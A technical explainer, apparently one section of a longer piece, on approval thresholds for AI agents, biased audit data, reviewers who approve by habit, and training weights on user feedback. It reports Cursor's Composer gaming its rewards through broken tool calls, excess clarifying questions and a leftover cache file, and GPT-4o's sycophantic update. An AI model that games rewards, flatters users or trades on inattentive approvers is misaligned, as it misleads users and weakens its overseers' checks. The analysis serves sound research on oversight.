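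*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that keeps fixed bans separate from scored decisions. A developer can forbid the agent to write to a production folder, and the program around the model enforces that ban before it considers any score. For other actions, a small statistical model computes a score from 13 properties, including the size of the change and how often the developer approved or denied similar actions. A high score means low risk. The agent proceeds silently if the score is above an upper threshold, and stops and asks if it is below a lower one. In between, it proceeds but adds a line to a summary that the developer can read afterwards. A refund agent could also have a middle band, where it pays the claim and lists it for inspection.

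A stricter threshold catches more bad actions but also interrupts more good ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a classifier that decides whether the coding agent may act without asking. A fast filter told to block when in doubt stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With a slower second check on the actions the filter flagged, the classifier stopped only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. The miss rates are rough because the test included only 52 dangerous actions.

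### Deriving the threshold from costs

Let $p$ be the chance that a claim is invalid, $L$ the loss from paying an invalid claim, $c$ the cost of a review, and $r$ the share of invalid claims that reviewers catch. If the agent pays without asking, the expected loss is $pL$. If it asks, the shop pays for the review and still loses money on the invalid claims that the reviewer misses, which comes to $c + (1-r)pL$. Asking is cheaper when

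$$c + (1-r)pL < pL, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{rL}.$$

The threshold should therefore be $t = c/(rL)$. With a review cost of $9, a loss of $180 and reviewers who catch every invalid claim, $t = 9/180 = 5\%$, and the agent would have sent the claim it scored at 6% to a person. The shop's current threshold of 10% would be right if reviewers caught only half of the invalid claims.

The threshold also depends on the size of the claim. The formula gives 20% for a $45 claim and 1% for a $900 claim, so one threshold for all claims is a compromise. The shop could instead have the agent ask whenever the expected loss $pL$ exceeds $c/r$, which is $9 here.

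The formula leaves out the harm that reviewers do when they reject valid claims. If they reject a share $f$ of valid claims and each mistake costs $F$ in lost goodwill, the threshold becomes $(c+fF)/(rL+fF)$. With $f$ = 2% and $F$ = $50, it rises from 5% to about 5.5%. This difference hardly matters here, but it would matter for a shop whose reviewers often reject valid claims.

### One reversal against two hundred audits

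The shop can take $c$ and $L$ from its accounts, but it needs feedback to check the agent's estimates of $p$, which may be wrong.

One reversal is very weak evidence of how often similar claims are invalid. If a reviewer checks one claim and finds it invalid, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar claims that are invalid runs from 2.5% to 100%. The lower end is 2.5% because, at that rate, a single check would still find an invalid claim 2.5% of the time. The reversal would sometimes happen whether the agent's 6% estimate was exactly right or its estimates were worthless. The interval also assumes that the reviewer picked the claim at random. If she opened it because something looked odd, the result is even weaker evidence about ordinary claims.

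Suppose instead that the shop draws a random sample of 200 claims from those that the agent paid automatically at scores between 5% and 10%. Reviewers check all of them and find 24 invalid, which is 12%. The 95% interval is about

$$0.12 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12\times 0.88}{200}},$$

or 7.5% to 16.5%. If the claims average $180, the expected loss is $21.60 a claim, against $9 for a review. Even at the bottom of the interval the loss is $13.50. Reviewing these claims would be worth the money as long as reviewers catch at least 42% of the invalid ones, or 67% if the true share is at the bottom of the interval.

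The audit costs $1,800. If reviewers catch everything, each later claim in this band saves the shop $12.60, so the audit pays for itself after 143 claims. A large shop would recover the cost quickly, but one that sees three such claims a month would need about four years.

### Moving the threshold or recalibrating the score

A score is calibrated if it matches how often claims are actually invalid, so that about 6% of the claims scored at 6% turn out to be invalid. Suppose the scores in the audit sample averaged 7.5%. If they were calibrated, the shop would expect 15 invalid claims, but the audit found 24. Calibrated scores would produce 24 or more by chance only about 2% of the time, so the agent probably underestimates how likely these claims are to be invalid.

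The shop's 10% threshold would be too high even if the agent's scores were accurate, since a 7.5% chance of losing $180 is an expected loss of $13.50 and a review costs $9. Lowering the threshold to 5% fixes this, but the scores in this band would still be too low by a factor of 1.6. If the same factor holds for lower scores, claims that the agent scores at 4% carry a risk of 6.4%, which is above the threshold, but they would still go through without a review.

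To recalibrate, the shop converts each raw score into the share of claims at that score that audits found invalid. A raw 7.5% becomes 12%, and an audit of the lower band would show what a raw 4% should become. The conversion is a small table between the model and the threshold, so the model's weights stay the same. Lowering the raw threshold to about 3.1% would have the same effect if every claim were for $180, but claims of different sizes need different thresholds, and one recalibration corrects the comparison for all of them.

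The shop should move the threshold when review costs, losses or the reviewers' catch rate change, or when it wants to take less risk. It should recalibrate the scores when they stop matching audited outcomes, for example after a change of model or when a new kind of fraud appears. If the agent underestimates risk only for electronics claims, those claims should get their own conversion table, because a correction for all claims would send many harmless book refunds to reviewers. Any of these changes can affect thousands of later decisions, so the shop also has to decide who may make them.

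### Payments that nobody checks

The shop had to pay for an audit because it can't answer the question from its ordinary records. People review the claims the agent refers to them but rarely look at the claims it paid. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) describe this difficulty in bail decisions in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases him. The released defendants aren't a random sample of all defendants, so a model's accuracy on them may differ from its accuracy on everyone. D'Amour (2025) makes the general point in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data come from the same decision system people want to improve.

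Suppose the refund agent pays 1,000 claims in a month. Reviewers check 80 of them, mostly because someone noticed a problem, and reverse 10. The estimated error rate is 1% if the shop counts the unchecked payments as correct, and 12.5% if it looks only at the checked ones. From these records, the shop can tell only that the true rate is between 1%, if the other 920 payments were all valid, and 93%, if they were all wrong.

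Statistical methods can narrow such a range if the right conditions hold. Lakkaraju and colleagues use the fact that some judges release more defendants than others. Their method, contraction, starts with the defendants a lenient judge released, whose outcomes are on record. The model picks which of these to detain until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge, and the researchers compare its failure rate with the stricter judge's. Contraction wouldn't help much with automatic refunds, because an agent with one threshold treats all claims with the same score alike, so there is no stricter or more lenient version of it to compare.

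*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single estimate under two assumptions. The first, overlap, is that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. The second is that, among cases with the same recorded facts, whether a case gets a label is unrelated to its outcome. Reviewers violate the second assumption if they open claims because of a customer's tone of voice, which nobody recorded.

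Overlap often fails as well. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some cases are so easy that people always decide them the same way, and if that decision hides the outcome, they never enter the labelled data. A model trained on the rest has to extrapolate to them. In the refund system, claims that score below 1% never reach a person, so a new fraud that imitated them could continue for months without producing a single verdict.

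Random audits meet both conditions because chance alone determines which payments a reviewer checks. The audit rate can differ between score bands. For example, the shop might check 2% of payments with scores below 5% and 20% of those with scores between 5% and 10%. To estimate the overall error rate, it would count each checked payment from the lower band as 50 payments and each from the upper band as 5.

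The shop can check a payment after making it, but not every decision can be checked this way. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with patients after cardiac arrest, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery anyone can observe. No later audit can show how the other patients would have done, so the study uses experts' judgements of those outcomes.

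### Updating the threshold a little at a time

A shop that audits a few payments every day may want to adjust the threshold as the verdicts arrive. One way to do so is to adapt a method that Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed for predictions that come with a margin of error. Their method produces a range for each prediction and aims for a fixed share $\alpha$ of misses, say 10%. After prediction number $i$, it records $\text{err}_i = 1$ if the true value fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and then adjusts its setting $\alpha_i$:

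$$\alpha_{i+1} = \alpha_i + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_i).$$

A miss lowers the setting, which widens the next range, while a hit raises it slightly and narrows the next range. With a step size $\gamma$ of 0.005, the method stayed close to its 90% target when Gibbs and Candès used it to predict how much stock prices would fluctuate. With a fixed setting, it failed badly on the stock of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

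For the refund agent, let $a$ be the share of invalid payments that the shop will accept, $g$ the step size, and "error" 1 if an audited automatic payment was invalid and 0 if it was valid. After each audited payment, the threshold changes by

$$t \leftarrow t + g(a - \text{error}).$$

With $a$ = 5%, a valid payment raises the threshold $t$ by $0.05g$ and an invalid one lowers it by $0.95g$, so one invalid payment cancels the effect of 19 valid ones. If $g$ is 0.005, one invalid payment lowers the threshold from 10% to 9.525%. A larger $g$ would make the threshold respond faster to a new fraud, but also overreact to invalid payments that cluster by chance.

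Gibbs and Candès prove that, whatever the data look like, the share of misses over $T$ predictions differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

If the setting starts at 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.005, this is $181/T$, or about 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 after 10,000. The proof relies on the setting reversing whenever it goes below 0 or above 1. Below 0, the range includes every possible value, so a miss is impossible and the setting rises. Above 1, the range is empty, so a miss is certain and the setting falls. Because the setting can't drift away, the share of misses has to approach the target. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one for such methods, since it holds only on average over the whole stream. The share of misses can still be high in a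 particular month or for one kind of case.

The guarantee doesn't carry over to the refund version. In the original, every step reveals an error or a success, whereas the shop learns the outcome only when it audits a payment. Unaudited payments must leave $t$ unchanged, because if they counted as successes, 19 of them would cancel a real error. The extremes of $t$ also work differently. If $t$ falls to 0, the agent pays nothing on its own, so the shop has no automatic payments to audit and $t$ stays at 0 until someone raises it. If $t$ reaches 100%, the agent pays everything, but errors may still stay below 5% because most customers are honest.

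Even with perfect verdicts, the update controls the average error rate, while the cost formula sets the highest risk at which the agent should pay a claim without review. Suppose 900 claims have a 1% chance of being invalid and 100 have a 20% chance. If the agent pays them all, 2.9% of its payments will be invalid, which is under the 5% target, so the threshold keeps rising. Yet each of the 100 risky claims carries an expected loss of $36, which a $9 review could have prevented. The shop should either choose a much lower $a$ or cap the threshold at the cost-based 5%, so that the gradual update can only move it below that cap.

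### When approval becomes a habit

All of this assumes that a person who gives a verdict has looked at the case, but a fair amount of evidence now shows that users of coding agents often haven't. Anthropic's post on building auto mode reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most prompts concern routine commands, so these rates don't prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, so they do object when a question seems to deserve thought.

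Anthropic also ran a test that comes close to measuring $r$ directly. While 1,053 paid testers worked with the coding agent, it replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with its own classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so developers working on their own code may be more careful, but they would have to be several times more careful before their approvals carried much information.

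People seem to become more lenient toward AI agents as they review more of their work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of code written by humans declined in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't becoming more generous in general. However, the study didn't measure the code's quality, and if the agents improved, some of the extra approval was deserved.

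Developers report the same habit. In a survey by Salerno, Gao and colleagues, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 33.6% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. Of those, 80 involved a user who had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved a prompt that showed a command without making its effect clear.

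People without a software background approve too much as well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, seven of them outside its task. One group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed those decisions until the agent asked. In this group, 148 out-of-task actions went through, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked.

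Approving actions without inspecting them is sometimes a sensible change in how people supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Their approvals are therefore weaker evidence about any single action than their interruptions are.

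A system that learns from approvals can't easily distinguish a user who trusts the agent from one who is tired of being asked. In *Hedwig*, five approvals of changes to a utility file make the agent less likely to ask about that file in later sessions. In the system's evaluation, an approval rate of 90% or more also switched on a preference for fewer check-ins. A typical Claude Code user, with an acceptance rate of 93% or 97%, would meet that threshold whether or not they read the prompts. Shukla and colleagues reduce this problem by also recording how carefully developers review changes. In a test with a simulated permissive developer, their system still asked about 4 of 11 operations.

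Suppose the refund agent refers 200 claims of $180 each to reviewers, and 24 are invalid. The table compares reviewers who catch every invalid claim with reviewers who catch 13.6% of them, the rate in Anthropic's test. The last row shows the result if the shop treated their verdicts as correct and used them in the gradual update with $a$ = 5% and $g$ = 0.005.

| | Reviewers catch all | Reviewers catch 13.6% |
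|---|---|---|
| Claims rejected | 24 | About 3 |
| Approval rate | 88% | 98.5% |
| Apparent expected loss per claim | $21.60 | $2.70 |
| Threshold after the update, from 10% | 3% | 13.5% |

The claims are the same in both columns. When reviewers approve out of habit, the shop concludes that it spends $9 to prevent a $2.70 loss, so it lets the agent pay riskier claims alone. Reviewers then see fewer of those claims, and the records contain even less evidence of the mistake.

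The cost formula also gives a higher threshold when reviewers are inattentive, but it does so because their reviews are worth less. With $r$ = 13.6%, $t$ is about 37%, and with $r$ = 5% it is 100%, so asking is never worth $9. This correctly reflects the value of those reviews, but raising the threshold doesn't make the claims any safer. The shop would do better to improve the reviews or find another check than to pay almost every claim without asking.

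The shop can find out which situation it is in by slipping a few claims it knows are invalid into the review queue, with payment disabled, and counting how many the reviewers reject. Anthropic's test measures $r$ the same way. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. Anthropic's classifier made a similar error in most of the misses that Anthropic examined: it identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent, such as the user's earlier approval of a similar action.

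A cautious team could raise the threshold based only on random audits, not ordinary approvals. But if every reversal immediately lowered the threshold, the agent would ask more and more often, since approvals would never raise it. That may be less safe than it looks, because Anthropic's testers performed worst after fifty prompts.

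## Training weights on feedback from use

If the refund agent keeps reading $18.00 as $180, a new threshold or memory entry won't help much, and the operator may want to train the weights. Companies already do this with feedback from live use, and in two well-documented cases the training also produced unwanted behaviour.

### From a correction to a change in the weights

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it scores every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the model gives 70% to "180", 20% to "18.00" and 10% to everything else for the amount on the receipt (treating each amount as one token). The reviewer's correction gives the operator a training example, with the claim and receipt as the input and "18.00" as the target.

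Training on such examples is supervised fine-tuning. It measures the model's error with a number called the loss, which here is $-\ln 0.20 = 1.61$ and would be zero if the model were certain of the right amount. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves each weight a small distance the other way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

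where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

For simplicity, suppose the step changes the three scores directly. The gradient for each score is the model's probability minus the correct probability (1 for "18.00" and 0 for the others), which gives −0.8 for "18.00", 0.7 for "180" and 0.1 for the rest. With $\eta$ = 0.5, the probability of "18.00" rises from 20% to 34%, which is still lower than the 56% for the wrong amount, "180".

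In a real model, nobody can adjust those three scores alone, because they depend on weights that the model also uses to read invoices, answer questions about deliveries and decide when to refuse. *Learning through Discernment* shows how the side effects can add up in an experiment where two small agents trained every night for 30 days on customer-service conversations that a benchmark had confirmed as successful. About three quarters of these were airline tasks. The larger model's success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks, but fell from 11% to 6% on retail tasks and from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which it never practised. The retail change is within the noise of a small test. There were only three runs per model, but telecom scores fell in all six, even though every training example was correct. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen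 model, so using an adapter doesn't limit the effects of training to the tasks the model practised.

A correction often comes with a criticism, and the operator has to decide whether to train on that too. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such data as triples of an input, a criticism of the first answer, and a revised answer. Early methods dropped the criticism and trained only on the revision. Some later methods keep the criticism in the input, so that the model learns to turn it into a better answer. But the model may also learn to follow criticism that is wrong, for example when a customer insists that an $18.00 receipt is for $180.

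### Verdicts and ratings as rewards

A verdict such as a thumbs-up doesn't give the model an answer to imitate, so developers use reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, and each gets a numerical reward, for example +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. Training then makes high-reward answers more likely and low-reward ones less likely.

Since reviewers use rating scales differently, developers often ask them to compare two answers instead. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) summarises the three stages behind InstructGPT, an early model from OpenAI. The model first trained on human demonstrations. A second model, the reward model, then trained on people's rankings of pairs of answers. Finally, the first model trained by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores, which predict how people would judge answers that nobody has rated. A common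 formula for the reward model, named after Bradley and Terry, is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers. If reviewers prefer A three times out of four, the gap between the rewards is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. It is 1.1 whether they prefer A because it is correct or because it flatters them.

Agents are also harder to train because one reward may cover a whole session. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the AI code editor company Cursor, explains that a session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that the final reward is a noisy signal of where the mistake was. If the refund reviewer reverses the $180 payment, training makes every step in that session less likely, including the correct order lookup. The lookup becomes likely again only because it also appears in many sessions that end well.

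### What has to surround the step

An operator therefore needs much more than the gradient step, starting with a filter that decides which feedback becomes training data. One version of the automatic reader in *Learning through Discernment* classified 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, often because the customer had thanked the agent for trying. The next version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict, and the error rate fell to 1.0%.

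The stricter filter also discarded most real successes, leaving about two lessons a day. Four of the five agents that used it scored 53 to 60 out of 100 on a shopping test after two weeks but 9 to 22 after 60 days, even though few of their lessons were wrong. Agents trained on the true outcomes stayed at about 62. The cause of the decline is unknown, so an operator can't assume that a little clean feedback will maintain an agent's performance.

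Training then averages the gradient over a batch of examples. If the errors in the feedback are independent, the noise in the average shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so 100 times as many examples cut it to a tenth. But a small shop may take a long time to collect a useful batch.

Before release, regression tests check the new weights on tasks that the old weights handled. They can reveal losses like the one on telecom tasks, if the tests cover them. A staged release then gives the new version to a small, randomly chosen share of users and compares their results with everyone else's, which is called an A/B test. If the results are bad, an operator who has kept the old weights ready can switch back to them.

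### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor runs this cycle on its customers' work several times a day. It started with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trained it on which suggestions users accepted and rejected. Cursor reported that the resulting version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar process for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Each cycle has four steps:

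1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, which is a saved version of the weights. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
2. Training computes new values for all the weights.
3. The new checkpoint goes through test suites that look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint to users.

The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the feedback should come from the same version that Cursor is training. Older feedback concerns mistakes that the current version may no longer make, and training on it increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Jackson and colleagues say that even with fresh data, the training signal is noisy and large batches are needed to see progress.

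One of the test suites, CursorBench, takes its tasks from real sessions of Cursor's own engineers, according to the company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks, and the typical request is short and leaves out a lot of detail. The tests therefore resemble real work much more closely than the public ones do, but they could miss a regression that affects only customers unlike Cursor's engineers.

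In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell 3.13%, and response time fell 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and it gave no baseline rates, numbers of users or margins of error. The first two measure what users did after they saw the work, which is better evidence than a click on "approve", although an edit can also stay in the code because nobody reviewed it.

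### Two ways to score well without doing the work

Cursor's rewards had faults that training amplified. Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because those calls never received a negative reward.

To see how this can happen, suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1. On a task that Composer fails nine times out of ten, real attempts earn −0.8 on average, so training makes them less likely. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 100%, so other actions become more likely. These can include broken calls, which training didn't penalize because they were left out of the data. Cursor, which hasn't said how it noticed the fault, fixed it by including broken calls as negative examples.

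Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. This fault was harder to fix because asking is sometimes right. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose anything on code it didn't write. If a good edit earns +1, a bad one −1 and a question 0, then an edit with a 40% chance of being good earns −0.2 on average, and asking scores better. Nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking more and more often, and without intervention the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function until the behaviour stabilised, though it hasn't published the new formula.

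A refund agent could go wrong in the same way. If the shop rewarded it only for payments that nobody reversed, it could score very well by referring every doubtful claim to a person.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are more likely to be caught in live training than in simulations, because real users want their work done and will complain. Each trick then helps developers find a fault in the training. The argument has some merit, but the reward alone could not have revealed either trick, because both raised it. Someone had to watch a separate measure, such as the rate of editing.

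The need for repairs of this kind also doesn't seem to end. While training Composer 2 on simulated tasks, Cursor saw it leave long reasoning in code comments or use none of its tools except the terminal. Cursor sometimes added new rewards in response. In one exercise, Composer 2.5 had to rebuild a deleted feature and recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file.

### Training on what users say next

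Users' replies often say what was wrong, and a reward of −1 throws that information away. Several methods from 2026 keep it by using the model as its own teacher. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from the observation that a model usually answers better once it has seen the user's complaint. They take the original answer and compute the probability of each of its tokens twice, once with only the earlier conversation $x$ in the prompt, and once with the user's reply $o$ added. For token $y_i$, the training signal is

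$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})},$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before that token. A positive value makes the token more likely in future, and a negative value makes it less likely.

In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that it should have said only yes or no. Adding the objection to the prompt makes the extra words much less probable, so training discourages them and leaves "YES" alone. If the user changes the subject instead, adding that message barely changes the probabilities, so training changes almost nothing.

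The training data came from 14,000 real conversations with about 50,000 replies. One set held conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback, and the other was a random sample. The table shows scores for Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model.

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
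| Following instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and selecting the conversations clearly helped. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on general chat but lost 1.2 on hard maths and coding.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tried a more obvious method, fine-tuning the smaller model on the answers in the selected conversations as if they were demonstrations. This did far worse, lowering the model's chat score from 37.9 to 18.9. Older and weaker models had written some of those answers, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. An operator who fine-tunes on raw transcripts may be training the agent to repeat its mistakes.

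*OpenClaw-RL* combines the two kinds of signal. A judge model reads each user reply and votes several times on whether it shows approval, and the majority vote becomes the reward. If the reply also contains a real correction, the judge turns it into a short hint. The system then trains the model towards what it would have written with the hint in its prompt. Because a bad hint can destabilise training, the system picks the hint that least changes the model's likely next words, and limits how much one hint can affect any token. It updates the weights after every 16 samples.

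Language models played three users: a student who wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The table gives the average number of sessions before the agent met a user's preference from its first reply three times in a row. Mem0 and Cognee are existing memory products.

| Method | All three users together | Each user separately |
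|---|---|---|
| Weights, from rewards and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Weights, from rewards only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Weights, from hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Memory, Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Memory, Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Training the weights beat memory only when the three users shared one model. When each user was handled separately, it did no better on average, and for the student it was slower than Mem0, taking 19.2 sessions rather than 13.4. The researchers note that memory takes up room in every later prompt, while trained weights don't. But the feedback consisted of simple style preferences, such as grading comments of at least 100 tokens, that one line of standing instructions could express. Based on these results, an operator has little reason to take on the extra tests and harder rollback of new weights for feedback like this.

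Both methods also assume that the user's reply is right. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method alone can't distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer the model towards harmful behaviour.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training on feedback can make a model sycophantic even when the feedback is sincere and plentiful. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

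OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains model updates. OpenAI first fine-tunes the model on good example answers, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

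OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each looked beneficial alone but "may have played a part" in the model's sycophancy when combined. It believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift. In some cases users' stored memories made the effect worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general. In a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It has not published an experiment that separates these causes.

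Adding a second reward signal can weaken the influence of the first, even if the first doesn't change. In an invented example, the primary signal scores a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, so training on it alone favours candour. A second signal, based on users' clicks, scores the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If OpenAI added the two signals with equal weight, the flattering answer would win by 1.7 to 1.5. Checking each signal separately might not reveal that the combined reward favours flattery.

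The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the test results were favourable, and later called that the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night, which reduced much of the harm within hours. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The new prompt could soften the behaviour, but removing the behaviour meant going back to the old weights and losing the update's other intended improvements.

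OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its other tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The statement includes no results showing whether these measures work.

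### Random noise, shared bias and wrong rewards

It is tempting to think that with enough users the mistakes in their feedback will cancel out. This is true only of mistakes that are independent of each other. Suppose each rating equals the true quality of an answer plus a bias $b$ that all raters share, plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected squared error of the average of $n$ ratings is

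$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

If the noise is one star and the shared bias is half a star, the typical error is about 1.1 stars with one rating, 0.51 with a hundred and 0.50 with ten thousand.

More ratings could make matters worse for the refund agent, because training would more reliably teach it to pay invalid claims. Suppose 95% of customers with invalid claims give a thumbs-up when the agent pays them, and 90% give a thumbs-down when it refuses. With rewards of +1 and −1, paying an invalid claim earns an average of 0.9 and refusing it earns −0.8, a gap of 1.7. With ten ratings of each action, the margin of error on that gap would be about 0.5, and ten thousand of each would reduce it to 0.015.

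*Learning through Discernment* found a milder version of this, in which the customers were sincere but couldn't see the database that showed whether the agent had done the job. They thanked it for work it had done wrongly, and 80% of the conversations the filter accepted were failures. After 30 days, the larger model's success rate on the airline tasks had fallen from 25% to 2%, while the same model trained on true outcomes reached 35%. The customers were simulated and the models were very small, but a bigger model given the same thanks would have had no more information about the outcome.

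Training can also amplify a bias that it picks up. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites evidence that people tend to prefer answers that match their own views. It also summarises a formal result that training will make a model endorse users' opinions more often if the answers it already gives tend to receive higher rewards when they do so, even if nobody intended to reward endorsement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes constraining training so that agreement with users can't increase, while keeping the model as close as possible to the one that unconstrained training would produce. Someone must first identify the bias and find a way to measure it, which OpenAI's release tests in April 2025 had not done.

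A badly specified reward is a separate problem, because it can do damage even when users' reactions are accurate. Cursor's users had no part in the decision to discard broken tool calls. Collecting more sessions would not have fixed the fault, because Cursor would have discarded the broken calls in those too. The fault went away only when the company changed the rule.

Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must lead to a better model. The GPT-4o update fits this view poorly, since the users who tried it seemed to like it. Bad code tends to fail eventually, and programmers then remove it, so their later behaviour corrects their first impression, but people who receive flattering advice may never find out that it was bad. A refund customer is in between, since she knows whether the money arrived and whether the agent was polite, but often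 not whether the shop's policy entitled her to the payment. Her ratings could reasonably help train how the agent writes to customers, but training its decisions to pay requires verdicts from someone who has checked the claim.

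## Why one demonstration rarely justifies a weight update

Suppose a reviewer takes over a refund claim and does everything right. A customer wants $180 back for a pair of headphones, and the system records each step as the reviewer opens the order, finds no itemised receipt and refuses to pay. The operator now has a complete demonstration from someone who checked the facts, and could train the agent on it that evening. The case against doing so has five premises:

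1. One example fits many different rules.
2. The person who gave it may be wrong, or may have a reason that applies only to that case.
3. A change to the weights also affects tasks that have nothing to do with the example.
4. The effects of the change are hard to inspect and hard to undo.
5. The operator can usually store the lesson somewhere cheaper.

The case against updating weights from one demonstration depends on several premises together. Ambiguous examples and mistaken reviewers make the lesson less likely to be right. Side effects and difficult rollback increase the harm if it is wrong, and an easier alternative reduces the benefit of a weight update even if it is right.

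### One claim, thirty-two rules

The headphones claim can be described by five features: it is for more than $150, has no itemised receipt, concerns electronics, comes from a new customer, and arrived on a Monday. Suppose the shop's real rule is to refuse any claim that has every feature on a list drawn from these five. Each feature is either on the list or not, so $2^5 = 32$ rules would produce the reviewer's refusal. One is the actual receipt rule. Another is "refuse new customers who write on Mondays", and the rule with an empty list is "refuse everything".

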